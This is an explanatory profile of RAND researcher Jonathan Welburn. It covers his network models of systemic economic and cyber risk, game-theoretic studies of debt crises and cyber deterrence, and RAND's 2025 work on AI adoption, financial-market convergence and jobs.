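# Jonathan Welburn on systemic risk and AI's effects on economic and security systems

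## Welburn's career and his models of shocks spreading between firms

Jonathan W. Welburn is a senior researcher at RAND, a US nonprofit policy research organisation, and a professor at its graduate school, the RAND School of Public Policy. He studies systemic risk, the chance that one failure spreads through connected firms, markets or systems and damages the whole. He holds a doctorate. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, lists his methods as operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocation), computational economics, and decision and risk analysis.

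His earlier work was mainly on supply chains, cybersecurity and deterrence, the subjects the National Press Foundation listed when it introduced him to journalists in 2021. Sponsors of that work included the Department of Defense and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). He sits on the Financial Research Advisory Committee of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research and on the councils of the Society for Risk Analysis and the Decision Analysis Society. RAND now describes his focus as economic security and stability under "transformative AI", and he has recently led studies of what widespread AI could do to labour markets, financial systems and the wider economy. He began studying AI with models he had already developed for ordinary companies.

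### Why look beyond banks

Welburn and his frequent co-author Aaron Strong, a RAND economist, describe systemic risk in *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (2021) as the result of risks spreading across interdependent systems. That description isn't specific to finance, but after the crisis of 2007–08 researchers applied the idea mostly to banks, because the crisis had spread through them. Some institutions had grown too big to fail, and an unexpected loss at one could reach others through the loans between them. In *Systemic cyber risks*, a talk from the first year of the pandemic, Welburn also blames habit, citing the strategist Thomas Schelling's warning that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable. A shortage of data on which firms supply which also held researchers back.

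The economist Vasco Carvalho had already observed that people were using the phrase "too interconnected to fail" well outside finance. He gives the example of Alan Mulally, then head of Ford, who asked Congress in 2008 to rescue Ford's competitors, arguing that the failure of one carmaker could disrupt the entire industry.

In *Too Interconnected to Fail* (2020), a commentary for the Wall Street Journal, Welburn and Strong argue that pooling risk can endanger the whole economy. Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud computing business, protects its customers against small mishaps, such as a fire in one data centre, better than most could protect themselves. But millions of customers then share a single point of failure. They compare this with collateralised debt obligations, the securities that bundled risky household loans before 2008. The bundle looked safer than the loans inside it until many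 of the loans went bad together. A large disruption at AWS, perhaps from a cyberattack, would likewise hit every sector and several government departments at once. Less visible firms, such as the payroll provider Workday, may be concentrating risk in the same way.

The comparison works for how losses are correlated, but less well for how long they last. A defaulted loan destroys wealth permanently, whereas a cloud provider's customers go back to work when the service returns, so their losses depend heavily on the length of the outage.

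### From company filings to a ranking

The evidence behind the commentary came from *Systemic Risk in the Broad Economy*, which Welburn, Strong and six colleagues published through RAND in January 2020. They mapped which firms supply which others, a structure called an interfirm network, starting with the annual reports (Form 10-K) that US public companies file with the Securities and Exchange Commission. As Welburn and Strong describe the rule, each company must name any customer or supplier that represents more than 10 percent of its revenue. The researchers extracted all of these links, used statistical inference to estimate which links below the threshold probably exist, and then calibrated the likely connections to financial data.

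They then used the map to simulate a loss at each of the top 1,000 firms, one at a time. Each loss equaled 1 percent of the firm's revenue, and they traced it up to the firm's suppliers and their suppliers, and down to its customers and their customers. The sum of the losses was the firm's aggregate impact.

The arithmetic underneath such models is input-output analysis, which the economist Wassily Leontief pioneered for whole sectors. In its simplest form, for losses that travel from suppliers to customers, it reads:

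x = (I − W)⁻¹ s

Here s lists the initial shock to each firm and x lists the final losses. W is a table of dependence, in which the entry in row i and column j is the percentage that firm i loses for each 1 percent lost by its supplier j. I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number one. The formula is the solution to x = s + Wx, which means that a firm's final loss equals its direct shock plus the losses that reach it through its suppliers. The solution can also be written as the sum s + Ws + W²s + ..., where the first term is the direct shock, the second is the effect on customers, the third is the effect on customers' customers, and so on. The sum approaches a finite total only if the losses shrink over successive rounds.

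In an invented example, firms A, B and C have sales of 100, 200 and 300, and A suddenly loses 10 percent of its sales. B loses 0.3 percent for each 1 percent A loses, so it loses 3 percent. C loses 0.1 percent for each 1 percent A loses and 0.4 percent for each 1 percent B loses, so it loses 1 percent plus 1.2 percent, or 2.2 percent. The three firms lose sales of 10, 6 and 6.6, so A's initial loss of 10 leads to a total loss of 22.6.

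The 22.6 fall in total sales overstates the loss of GDP, which counts only value added, meaning a firm's sales minus what it paid other firms for inputs. When B sells less, part of its lost revenue is money it would have paid its suppliers, so adding up every firm's lost sales counts that money more than once. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that inputs bought from other firms make up 20 percent of A's sales, 50 percent of B's and 60 percent of C's, and that purchases fall in proportion to sales. Value added then falls by 8, 3 and 2.64, or 13.64 in all. The network still enlarges the shock, but by much less in value added than in sales.

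Welburn says Amazon topped the list, closely followed by Apple, Comcast and AT&T, and the commentary names the same four. His own chart of the top twenty also has Amazon first, but it puts Comcast second, Apple seventh and AT&T ninth, with UnitedHealth, Walmart, Prudential Financial and CVS Health in between. Both versions support his main point, since Bank of America and Citigroup are the only large commercial banks in the top twenty, although insurers appear several times.

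The ranking measures how much a small loss at each firm would reduce GDP, not how likely the loss is or what would happen if the firm collapsed. The chart's scale runs to $90 billion, while 1 percent of annual sales at Walmart, the largest American company by revenue, was then about $5 billion. Impacts that large imply that the model multiplies a shock many times over. *Interdependence Across the National Critical Functions* (Prier, Strong and Welburn, 2023), which uses a later sector-level model, puts the highest multiplier at about 1.8. The two models measure different things, but the gap is wide enough that the 2020 chart is more useful for its ranking of firms than for its dollar amounts.

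In *The Global Economy at the Firm-Level*, Welburn, Strong and colleagues (2023) extended the approach worldwide. They again took data on customers and suppliers, inferred the missing links and estimated input-output ties between individual firms. They found that a shock to a single firm can meaningfully affect aggregate output, that the firms capable of this belong to many sectors, and that the latent risk varies by country. Another study of the global supply network, *Inequality in economic shock exposures across the global firm level supply network*, found that rich countries expose poor countries to more systemic risk than the other way round.

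### Links that nobody has observed

Connections between firms matter to the economy as a whole. *Firms, Destinations, and Aggregate Fluctuations*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), attributes roughly three times as much of the economy's ups and downs to links between firms as to the direct effect of shocks at individual firms. Bahal and Lenzo (2022) estimate that network spillovers accounted for about 72 percent of the fall in US real GDP in the second quarter of 2020, and that most of the damage spread downstream, from suppliers to customers. Identifying which firms matter most is harder, because that depends on links that the researchers have had to guess.

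Coarser data would avoid the guessing but hide individual companies. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (2025) points out that one standard international table divides the world into just 56 sectors and 40 countries. Such a table can't show single firms, yet research on national datasets has found that systemic risk lies with firms in critical positions in the network. Pichler and colleagues (2023) write in *Building an alliance to map global supply networks* that detailed data exist for single firms and their direct partners, but aren't linked to data on the rest of the economy.

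In *Estimating systemic importance with missing data in input-output graphs* (Geneson, Moon and colleagues, 2023), Welburn, Strong and three co-authors examined how wrong a ranking of firms can become when data are missing. Their measure of importance, the influence vector, can be understood as a random walk through the economy. The walker usually moves from a firm to one of its suppliers, chosen in proportion to how much the firm buys from each, but with probability α, which stands for labour's share in production, jumps to a firm at random. A firm's score is the share of time the walker spends there. Google's original PageRank scored web pages in the same way.

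Suppose the data lack at most a share δ of each firm's purchased inputs. The authors prove that the errors in all the scores, added together, cannot exceed

(δ/α) × (1 − α)(2 − δ)/(1 − δ).

If α is one half and a tenth of every firm's inputs are missing, the limit on the error is about 0.21, compared with scores that sum to 1. For small gaps, the worst-case error is roughly proportional to the missing share. If each dollar of trade goes missing at random and no link is too small, the error shrinks toward zero as the network grows.

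But when the gaps are concentrated on particular firms, the error need not shrink, however small the share of firms affected. They prove this with an example economy in which nearly every firm buys almost everything from one supplier and a little from another. If the records of the main supplier's sales to those firms are deleted, the minor supplier replaces it at the top with close to the highest possible score.

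This is a worst case, and the problem may be smaller in real data. But the gaps in company filings look more like the worst case than like random gaps, because the threshold removes small links by design and the disclosure rule does not apply to private companies. The 2020 ranking is also sensitive to the links because of how it measures influence. Earlier work had shown that, in the standard model that Geneson and colleagues use, a sector's influence equals its share of sales, so a ranking by influence would be a ranking by size. In Welburn's chart, Walmart ranks fourth, below Amazon, Comcast and UnitedHealth, which have smaller revenues and owe their higher positions to the estimated network.

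Hungary's detailed records of trade between firms allow a direct test of reconstruction. In *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction*, Devetak and Mandel (2026) hid the real links and tried to rebuild the network from firms' total sales and purchases. The standard method tends to link any two large firms, even a forestry company and a carmaker that would rarely trade. Adding known flows between industries corrected this, and the rebuilt network matched the sector totals almost perfectly. The systemic risk scores of individual firms were still wrong, so a reconstructed network can match published totals without correctly identifying which firms are dangerous. The result does not apply directly to RAND's work, because its researchers started with some observed links.

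### How easily firms replace a supplier

The Open Markets Institute's *Systemic Supply Chain Risk* gives "maybe" as its answer to whether systemic supply chain risks exist at all. It describes how flooding after Hurricane Katrina in 2005 shut the only US plant making Folgers coffee for three weeks. There was no coffee shortage, because other manufacturers made up the lost supply. The paper argues that almost every market has spare capacity and rival products, so it is hard to imagine an entire industry being unable to operate for long.

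The basic formula can't account for the rival coffee makers. Each entry in W is fixed, so a customer keeps losing output at the same rate no matter how long it has had to find another supplier. In the invented example, suppose B finds another source for half of what A failed to deliver, so it loses 0.15 percent rather than 0.3 percent for each 1 percent lost by A. B's loss drops to 1.5 percent, C's drops to 1.6 percent, and total lost sales fall from 22.6 to 17.8, not counting any gains by the new supplier.

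Prier and colleagues acknowledge that their model did not capture substitution, which they consider likely in some cases. For example, fuel that cannot travel by rail may go by road or pipeline, and wireless networks may replace lost cables. They advise keeping such alternatives independent of each other, so that one event cannot disable both. Geneson and colleagues name models with a more flexible degree of substitution as a possible extension.

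How much this weakens the 2020 ranking depends on the product and the time allowed for switching. Shoppers can change coffee brands immediately, but a company that keeps its records and software with one cloud provider needs much longer to move them. Welburn and Strong worry most about firms that are this hard to replace. In *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020), Elliott, Golub and Leduc model firms that protect themselves by buying each essential input from several suppliers. The economy in their model withstands isolated failures well, but under some conditions an arbitrarily small shock to the whole system can still cause a steep fall in output. If they are right, shocking one firm at a time understates the danger from events that strike many firms together, and may overstate the danger from any single company.

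Small shocks are also an uncertain guide to large ones. The formula is linear, so doubling the shock doubles every loss. In *Tail Risk in Production Networks*, Dew-Becker finds, both in theory and in the data, that a sector's importance under a large negative shock differs greatly from its importance by local measures such as share of sales. *Nonlinear Production Networks with an Application to the COVID-19 Crisis* estimates that nonlinear effects may have added between 10 and 100 percent to the impact of the Covid-19 shock. A list based on 1 percent losses could therefore misjudge both how much damage an outright failure would do and which failures would be worst.

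### Systemically important entities

These doubts matter in practice because the US government wants to identify systemically important entities, which are firms or organisations whose disruption would cause large losses across the economy. The CISA Cybersecurity Advisory Committee's *Building Resilience and Reducing Systemic Risk to Critical Infrastructure* (2022) describes them as the entities responsible for the assets and systems that underlie the National Critical Functions. These are 55 activities that CISA considers vital to the country, such as distributing electricity and conducting elections.

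Welburn has worked on the problem for CISA more than once. *Identifying Critical IT Products and Services* (Romanosky, Bordeaux and colleagues, including Welburn, 2022) recommends a supply-chain method for gauging the potential impact of publicly traded information technology and communications companies. *Identifying and prioritizing systemically important entities* (Bordeaux, Welburn and colleagues, 2023) covers systemically important entities more broadly. By November 2024, the agency was identifying organisations to designate under a national security memorandum, according to *CISA Working to Identify Systemically Important Entities* (Smith, 2024).

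A method that relies on public companies' filings covers some candidates far better than others. Dyn, the internet company whose 2016 outage Welburn and Strong describe as a missed wake-up call, was privately held at the time and filed no 10-K. It would have appeared in the data only if a listed company had reported it as a major customer or supplier.

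## Cyberattacks, debt crises and deterrence in Welburn's models

Systemic cyber risk is the risk that losses from a cyberattack or software failure spread far beyond the organisation first hit. Welburn illustrated it in his 2020 talk with the 2016 attack on Dyn, which ran part of the system that turns website names into the numerical addresses of computers. Attackers flooded Dyn's servers with junk traffic, and Amazon, Netflix, PayPal, CNN and the Swedish government all lost service, although nobody had attacked them directly.

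### How cyber losses spread

Welburn and Strong distinguish three kinds of failure. In a cascading failure, trouble at one firm spreads to the firms that depend on it, as happened at Dyn. In a common-cause failure, many firms use the same flawed software or hardware, and an attacker exploits the flaw at all of them. Welburn's example is WannaCry, malware that spread worldwide in 2017. Independent failures are separate incidents that add up, with no link between the victims and no shared flaw. Welburn thinks that attacks are generally more likely to cascade than data breaches are, presumably because a firm that has lost data can usually still serve its customers. A shared flaw can lead to either an attack or a breach.

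The quantitative model in Welburn and Strong's 2021 paper covers cascading failures, applying the input-output arithmetic behind the firm ranking to cyber incidents. They compared its results with one case in which the damage was known. Although a single comparison can reveal that a model is flawed, it provides little evidence that the model is accurate, especially for incidents larger than any on record.

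In a common-cause failure, one flaw damages many firms directly. In the invented economy of three firms with sales of 100, 200 and 300, a 10 percent loss at firm A alone led to total lost sales of 22.6. If one software flaw instead costs every firm 10 percent directly, B also loses the 3 percent that reaches it from A, and C also loses 1 percent from A and 5.2 percent from B. Total lost sales are 84.6, of which 60 is direct damage. The network adds about 40 percent to the direct damage here, whereas it more than doubled the loss that began at A. So the damage from a flaw in widely used software depends mostly on how many firms run the software, which a map of suppliers and customers doesn't show. Insurers also have good reason to fear this kind of failure, because they rely on their customers not all claiming at once.

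Both men had already worked on the problem of unknown direct damage as co-authors of *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2018), a RAND study. The team first estimated the value at risk in each country and industry, then the share of it that cyber incidents might destroy, and then the knock-on losses, using input-output data for more than 60 countries. Their estimates ranged from $275 billion to $6.6 trillion for direct costs, and from $799 billion to $22.5 trillion (1.1 to 32.4 percent of world GDP) for total costs.

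The knock-on losses roughly triple the direct cost at both ends of that range. The highest direct estimate is already 24 times the lowest, so nearly all of the uncertainty comes from assumptions about the incidents and very little from the network. The team offered the figures to show how sensitive such estimates are to their inputs, so the upper end is not a forecast.

### What past losses can show

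Recorded losses are much smaller. NotPetya, malware that disabled companies around the world in June 2017, is usually estimated to have caused about $10 billion in losses, or about 0.01 percent of world output that year. The Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, puts the combined losses from WannaCry and NotPetya at over $10 billion. It also cites a count by the Cyentia Institute and RiskRecon of more than 800 incidents in ten years that each harmed several organisations, with the number growing by about 20 percent a year. The 2018 study covered all cybercrime, not single attacks, so these figures don't contradict it outright, but they suggest that losses often spread and seldom reach the scale people fear.

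How reassuring this is depends on how rare the feared event is. A 25-year record with no trillion-dollar cyberattack is strong evidence against a 20 percent annual risk, because the chance of such a record would then be 0.8²⁵, or about 0.4 percent. If the annual risk were 2 percent, the chance would be about 60 percent, so the record is only weak evidence against a catastrophe that comes once in fifty years on average.

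Even this calculation assumes a complete record and a constant risk. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* notes that data are sparse and that victims sometimes hide incidents, which makes it nearly impossible to estimate extreme losses from past events alone. Many analysts use hypothetical scenarios instead, but their methods and assumptions differ so much that the results are hard to compare. The risk has probably changed too, because firms have moved onto a few cloud providers and attackers have begun to use AI. In a 2022 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Forscey, Bateman and colleagues say the true size and distribution of systemic cyber risk are unknown, but they urge governments and companies to start reducing it anyway.

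### Debt crises as games

At the University of Wisconsin–Madison, Welburn worked with Kjell Hausken of the University of Stavanger to study how governments in debt choose whether to repay and how their lenders choose whether to keep lending. They used game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. In an input-output model, by contrast, firms pass on losses mechanically.

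Welburn and Hausken's first model, in *A game theoretic model of economic crises* (2015), has five kinds of players: countries, central banks, banks, firms and households. Their follow-up paper, *A Game-Theoretic Model with Empirics of Economic Crises* (2015), adds international financial organisations as a sixth. All six can borrow, lend and default. Countries also tax, spend and invest, central banks set inflation targets, firms hire and trade, and households consume. Welburn and Hausken look for a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing only its own choices.

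A borrower in the model defaults when the interest it owes exceeds the penalty for defaulting. Suppose a country owes 100 and the penalty is equivalent to 6. It would pay interest at 5 percent but default at 7 percent. A lender who raises the rate to cover the risk of default can therefore cause the default. Welburn and Hausken describe a vicious cycle in which defaults push up interest rates and higher rates cause more defaults. They suggest that central banks cut rates quickly when many borrowers are close to defaulting.

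A crisis can pass from one country to another through credit, when a borrower's default leaves its lender poorer, or through trade. In one simulation of two identical countries, a 40 percent fall in one country's productivity cuts its imports from 15 to 9, and the other's exports fall by the same amount. Two countries can also suffer at the same time without contagion, for example when interest rates rise for both. These crises can happen even if every player behaves rationally.

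The paper's main test uses Greek and German data from 2007 and 2008 and treats Germany as Greece's only lender. Germany first chooses an interest rate and its own spending, then Greece decides how much to borrow and spend and whether to default. When the penalty for default is low, Greece defaults whatever rate Germany sets. When the penalty is a hundred times higher, Germany charges 10.2 percent and Greece repays. Welburn and Hausken conclude that Germany could have prevented a default only by forgiving debt or by making default more painful, which is how they interpret the threat to expel Greece from the European Union.

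This account of the bargaining is plausible, but the researchers chose the size of the penalty that decides the outcome. Some of the results are also hard to believe. In the low-penalty case, Greek public consumption reaches €321 billion in 2008, more than the country's entire annual output of about €221 billion, and Greece borrows €258 billion in the year it defaults. A longer simulation, which rules out default, tracks Greek output and borrowing from 2005 to 2011 fairly well, but it puts average public investment at €2.8 billion a year, when the actual figure was €36.2 billion. Welburn and Hausken call the game with Germany "strictly normative", meaning it shows what the players ought to do given their goals and does not fully explain what they did.

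Evidence of contagion between European governments is weaker than the politics of the time suggested. *Contagion in the European Sovereign Debt Crisis* uses the price of insurance against default by thirteen governments from 2005 to 2011 and data on the financial links between them. In its simulations, one government's default has only small effects on the others. Welburn and Hausken similarly found that a 30 percent fall in Greek productivity leaves Germany almost unaffected, because Greece buys only about 1 percent of German exports. But market prices may have been calm partly because investors expected a rescue. If so, the prices are weaker evidence of what would have happened without one.

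### When beliefs change

Contagion can spread without loans or trade if lenders lose confidence. The 2015 follow-up leaves this out by assuming complete information, which means that every player knows every relevant fact about the others. Welburn examined the role of beliefs in *Crises Beyond Belief* (2020), which he wrote alone.

An invented loan shows how little a belief has to change. The loan repays 110, or 40 if the borrower defaults, while a safe asset pays 102. If p is the lender's estimate of the chance of default, the expected repayment is

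110(1 − p) + 40p = 110 − 70p.

This exceeds 102 only if p is below 8/70, or about 11.4 percent. A lender who puts the chance of default at 10 percent expects 103 and makes the loan. At 12 percent, the lender expects 101.6 and buys the safe asset. If the borrower needed the new loan to repay an old one, the refusal causes the default the lender feared. A default in a neighbouring country might be enough to raise the estimate by two points, even if nothing about the borrower has changed and the two countries have no dealings with each other.

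The lender could ask for a higher repayment instead of refusing the loan. At a 12 percent chance of default, a promise to repay about 110.45 would bring the expected repayment back to 102. But this works only if the higher repayment doesn't make default more likely, and it may for a borrower near its threshold.

*Debt Crises Between a Country and an International Lender* (Hausken and Welburn, 2024) models a country that can repay its debt, borrow on the markets, ask an international lender for a loan, or default. The lender can approve or refuse the loan. Hausken and Welburn solve the game backwards, working out the best choices in the second period and then in the first. A country that gets the loan borrows less from the markets, but it borrows more if it expects to be richer later or already has large debts.

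### Deterring an attacker who may not be identified

Welburn's work on cyber deterrence also concerns what one side believes about the other. In *Insight on the Strategy of Cyber Deterrence Through Game Theory* (2019), he and his RAND colleagues Justin Grana and Karen Schwindt list three ways to discourage an attack: punishment, denial (making success unlikely) and deception. Their model deals with punishment, which is difficult in cyberspace because the victim may not know who attacked, or even that an attack took place. A state also can't easily prove it can strike back, because many cyberweapons rely on flaws that the target doesn't know about and could fix after a demonstration.

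The model appears in Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2019), *Deterrence and Cheap Talk*, a working paper that became the journal article *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (2022). It has one attacker and one defender. The defender's ability to retaliate is either strong or weak, and only the defender knows which. The defender first announces that it is strong or weak. The announcement may be false, and it has no direct effect on the defender's payoff. The attacker then decides whether to attack, an unreliable alarm sounds or stays silent, and the defender decides whether to retaliate.

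Leave the announcements aside for a moment. If the attacker never attacked, every alarm would be false, the defender would ignore them all, and attacking would become safe. If it always attacked, the defender would always retaliate, and attacking would stop paying. The attacker therefore attacks some of the time. When punishment is severe enough, the rate β is the one at which the defender, on hearing an alarm, gains nothing on average by retaliating:

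β = fw / (ar + fw).

Here a is the chance of an alarm after an attack and f is the chance of a false alarm. The defender gains r from punishing a real attack and loses w from punishing an innocent party. With invented values of 0.7 for r and 0.8 for w, an alarm that catches 90 percent of attacks and has a 10 percent chance of a false alarm gives an attack rate of about 11 percent. If it catches 60 percent and the chance of a false alarm is 50 percent, the rate rises to about 49 percent. Deterrence is incomplete whenever false alarms are possible, because the formula then gives an attack rate above zero.

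Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020), whose model Welburn's team builds on, studied deterrence against several possible attackers in *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*. They found that improving both the detection of attacks and the identification of attackers strengthens deterrence, but improving only one of them may weaken it. They also found that when the most aggressive attacker becomes more aggressive, the others do too.

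If the attacker believed every announcement, a defender would sometimes gain by lying, for instance by claiming strength it lacked. Defenders therefore won't always be honest, but their announcements can still carry some information. In the equilibrium that Welburn and colleagues construct, a strong defender always claims to be strong, and a weak one sometimes bluffs. This equilibrium requires that attacks can be attributed fairly well, that the defender is not too likely to be strong, and that a weak defender's retaliation is mild. In their example, such signals cut the chance of an attack from 77.2 to 71.5 percent.

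The reduction comes from the defender's admissions of weakness. Their formulas imply that the attacker attacks about 87 percent of the time after a claim of strength and only 41 percent after an admission of weakness. A defender that has claimed strength retaliates whatever the alarm shows, so the attacker gains nothing by holding back. One that has admitted weakness retaliates only after an alarm, so the attacker can gain by holding back. The size of the benefit also depends on what signalling is compared with. With the same numbers, the model has another equilibrium in which announcements carry no information and the attacker attacks only 41 percent of the time. Signalling makes attacks more common than they are in that equilibrium, but the defender is still better off. Welburn and colleagues leave open which equilibrium the players would reach.

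In a second example, signalling nearly triples the chance of an attack, from 26 to 73 percent, but leaves the defender slightly better off, because the defender punishes innocent parties less often and more of the attacks come when it is strong. They call this "anti-deterrence". The result depends on assuming that a strong defender recovers 90 percent of the harm of an attack by retaliating. That might be reasonable if retaliation stops an attack in progress, but it is much less reasonable for stolen secrets or a hospital that has already lost its records. The model also has no further rounds in which the attacker could hit back.

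The Stimson Center (2025) considers cyber deterrence mainly a question of political resolve and recommends that states communicate and signal more effectively. In the game, resolve amounts to the gains and losses from retaliating. The researchers fix these in advance, so the model can't show how a government might acquire resolve. It does suggest that clearer statements will achieve little if a state gives up nothing by making them. Welburn and colleagues propose studying signals that require a sacrifice, such as using up a cyberweapon to prove that others exist.

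The deterrence models are harder to test than the debt models, which researchers can at least compare with Greek accounts. According to an article in War on the Rocks, when a threatened state does nothing, there is often no way to know whether the threat worked or the state had never planned to attack. Cyberattacks themselves may also go undetected. In the example where signalling reduces attacks, the alarm detects 80 percent of them and sounds falsely 45 percent of the time. Welburn and colleagues chose these values to show that the effect is possible.

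## How AI could create or amplify economic and security risk

Welburn's main work on AI began to appear in September 2025, when RAND started releasing a volume of seven reports on how American industries are adopting the technology. He led the project and was first author of its overview, *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy Is the Future of Competing Demands* (Welburn, Garber and colleagues, 2025). In RAND's summary of the volume, AI offers large potential gains, but there is an urgent need to manage its risks. The researchers think AI could raise productivity growth and ease the federal debt, but could also harm privacy, oversight and social cohesion. They add that even the best analysis gives little insight into what will happen to jobs.

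RAND's *Rethinking Social and Economic Policy Systems* describes the volume's central question as how the pace of AI adoption will affect different sectors and, through them, the country. In *AI Is Making Jobs, Not Taking Them*, published in Barron's in October 2025, Welburn and RAND economist Vegard Nygaard argued that the speed of adoption will shape the near future more than the speed of AI development. Adoption has been slow and uneven, which they think gives workers time to adapt and governments time to prepare.

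Adoption is sensible to study when assessing systemic risk, because a failure can spread only through systems that people rely on. Even a mediocre model could disrupt banking if every bank used it to approve payments. RAND's *COMPASS* (2025), a procedure for tracing the effects of a disruption, also lists AI adoption beside pandemics and natural disasters. But adoption depends partly on ability, since firms have more reason to buy a system that can finish a job alone than one that needs constant checking. A jump in ability could therefore shorten the time that Welburn and Nygaard are counting on.

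### Where four sectors stood in 2025

The volume's evidence on particular industries comes from *Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Sectoral Transformation* (Buenaventura, Shenk and colleagues, 2025), which has eight authors, including Welburn. It introduces the AI Capabilities Framework, a scale of AI ability used to rate a sector's current uses of AI and anticipate later ones. One mark of the higher levels is sustained operation without a person directing each step. A program that summarises company accounts for an analyst would rank low, and one that ran a portfolio by itself for weeks would rank much higher. The ratings are based on the AI found in use in each sector, so a sector can rank low even when more capable systems are on sale.

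The researchers found all four sectors mostly at the lower levels. Health care had moved least beyond those levels, though they expect AI to affect its workforce, the fairness of care and patients' health. In climate and energy, companies were starting to explore sustained autonomous operation, and the concerns included inaccurate or biased models, rising emissions and competition for resources. Transport had made some advances towards the same kind of autonomy. In finance, some systems for trading and investment, risk management and customer service were beginning to show higher capabilities.

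Buenaventura and colleagues warn that AI in finance could pose new systemic risks that "differ markedly" from those of traditional algorithmic trading. One possible risk is strategy convergence, in which many trading systems come to buy or sell at the same moment because they act alike.

### How a small shock could become a sell-off

Markets stay orderly partly because traders disagree. Suppose that each of 100 funds either buys or sells one unit of a share, with equal probability. If they decide independently, buyers and sellers mostly cancel out, and the typical imbalance (the standard deviation) is 10 units. If the correlation between any two funds' decisions is ρ, the typical imbalance among n funds is

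√(n + n(n − 1)ρ).

With a correlation of one half, the imbalance rises to about 71 units. The market has to absorb seven times as much one-sided trading, even though no fund has become larger or more reckless.

The fall in price can cause more selling. Let s be the initial fall, and suppose that each 1 percent fall makes the funds sell enough to lower the price another k percent. The total fall is s + ks + k²s + ..., or s/(1 − k). Welburn uses the same arithmetic for losses spreading between firms. If some funds sell while others look for bargains, k might be 0.3, and a 1 percent shock becomes a fall of 1.4 percent. If nearly all of them sell, k might be 0.9, and the same shock becomes a fall of 10 percent. Once k reaches 1, the price keeps falling until someone with a different strategy buys.

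Trading programs could act alike long before modern AI. In the crash of October 1987, many institutions were using portfolio insurance, a strategy that sold as prices fell, and in August 2007 several quantitative funds with similar holdings lost heavily within days. AI probably changes how the similarity arises and how easily anyone can spot it. People wrote the older rules, so a firm or a regulator could read them and work out when they would trigger a sale. Systems that learn their strategies may converge unintentionally because they learned from the same data or run on the same model, and their similarity might stay hidden until the market behaves unusually. Systems that read the news could also all react to the same false story.

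Convergence may not go this far, because a fund that trades exactly as its rivals do earns little and so has an incentive to differ. Agreement can also be harmless. If every system correctly concludes that a share is worth 5 percent less, the price drops by 5 percent and stays there. The danger is greater when funds sell because the price has fallen, for example to repay loans or stay within a risk limit, since each sale then gives other funds a reason to sell.

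In December 2025, the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, received a report on AI and systemic risk from members of its scientific committee and their colleagues. According to the Center for Financial Stability's *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Stephen Cecchetti, Robin Lumsdaine and their two co-authors emphasise AI's substantial benefits, but also examine how it could amplify or alter existing systemic risks or create new ones. Their view agrees closely with RAND's and shows that specialists outside RAND take the possibility seriously, though it doesn't establish how likely an AI-driven sell-off is.

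### Finance since the 2025 report

*The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), from the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, provides more direct evidence of what financial firms are doing. The centre surveyed 628 organisations, including 352 financial firms and 130 regulators, between October 2025 and January 2026, according to Digital Today (2026). The centre found that 52 percent of the financial firms were adopting agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out tasks with some independence. Of all the financial firms, 29 percent were running pilots and 23 percent had gone further.

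These averages lean towards newer companies. Financial technology firms made up 203 of the 352, and 57 percent of them were adopting agents, compared with 45 percent of traditional institutions. The lower figure matters more for systemic risk, because the largest banks and insurers are traditional institutions. Four of the five most common uses of AI were back-office functions, such as automating processes and writing software, and just over half of the firms spent less than $100,000 a year on AI.

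The 2025 placement of finance is therefore only partly right. Most uses probably still belonged at the lower levels when the survey ended, although the Cambridge researchers didn't use RAND's scale and firms may apply the word "agentic" too broadly. But almost a quarter of firms have taken agents past the pilot stage, so it is no longer accurate to say that a few systems are just beginning to show higher capabilities. AI agents have also improved since January, so the survey is more likely to understate their current use than to overstate it.

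The survey gives mixed evidence on strategy convergence. Many firms depend on the same suppliers. 63 percent build internal workflows on outside models, 76 percent use OpenAI's models, and 57 percent use Google's. But two banks can use the same model for different jobs, and a shared model that drafts emails can't start a sell-off. As long as most uses remain in the back office, an outage or a security flaw at a shared supplier seems the more immediate danger. Welburn and Strong had the same worry about Amazon's cloud business in 2020, and the three largest cloud providers now serve more than 80 percent of the surveyed firms. Regulators are more concerned about this concentration than the firms are (43 percent against 28 percent), but 48 percent of regulators are only exploring AI or not using it.

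### Growth and jobs

*Macroeconomic Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is the volume's study of the whole economy. RAND lists Anujin Nergui, who also worked on the sector report, among its authors. In the Barron's commentary, Welburn and Nygaard described RAND's macroeconomic research as their own. Using census surveys of American businesses, they put AI adoption at just above 2 percent in transport and warehousing and roughly 10 percent in finance and insurance. Even in information technology, only 25 percent of businesses used generative AI to produce goods and services.

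The 10 percent figure for finance is far below the Cambridge finding that 81 percent of financial firms are adopting AI at some level. Most of the gap probably arises because the researchers asked different questions of different firms. The Cambridge survey covers firms around the world that chose to respond, and it counts a pilot project as adoption. A census survey also reaches many small insurance agencies and brokers with no interest in AI. Both figures can be right, but only the census figure supports the claim that adoption is slow.

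Welburn and Nygaard also report that more businesses said AI had increased their employment than said it had reduced it. This is evidence against mass layoffs in 2025, but the comparison counts businesses rather than jobs. If 60 firms each hired one person because of AI and 40 each dismissed five, there would be a net loss of 140 jobs even though most of the affected firms had grown. The same research found that a substantial share of businesses plan to give human tasks to AI in the near future.

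Welburn and Nygaard say fears are exaggerated because people confuse exposure with automation. They cite an OpenAI study estimating that language models could affect at least half the tasks of 19 percent of workers, but argue that a job is more than a list of tasks. That is a good reason to doubt that whole occupations will vanish, but employers can cut jobs without automating any of them completely. If AI takes over 30 percent of the work of each of ten employees, seven can do what remains. The other three could lose their jobs unless the firm finds more work for them, and Welburn and Nygaard accept that the outcome depends on how many new tasks AI creates.

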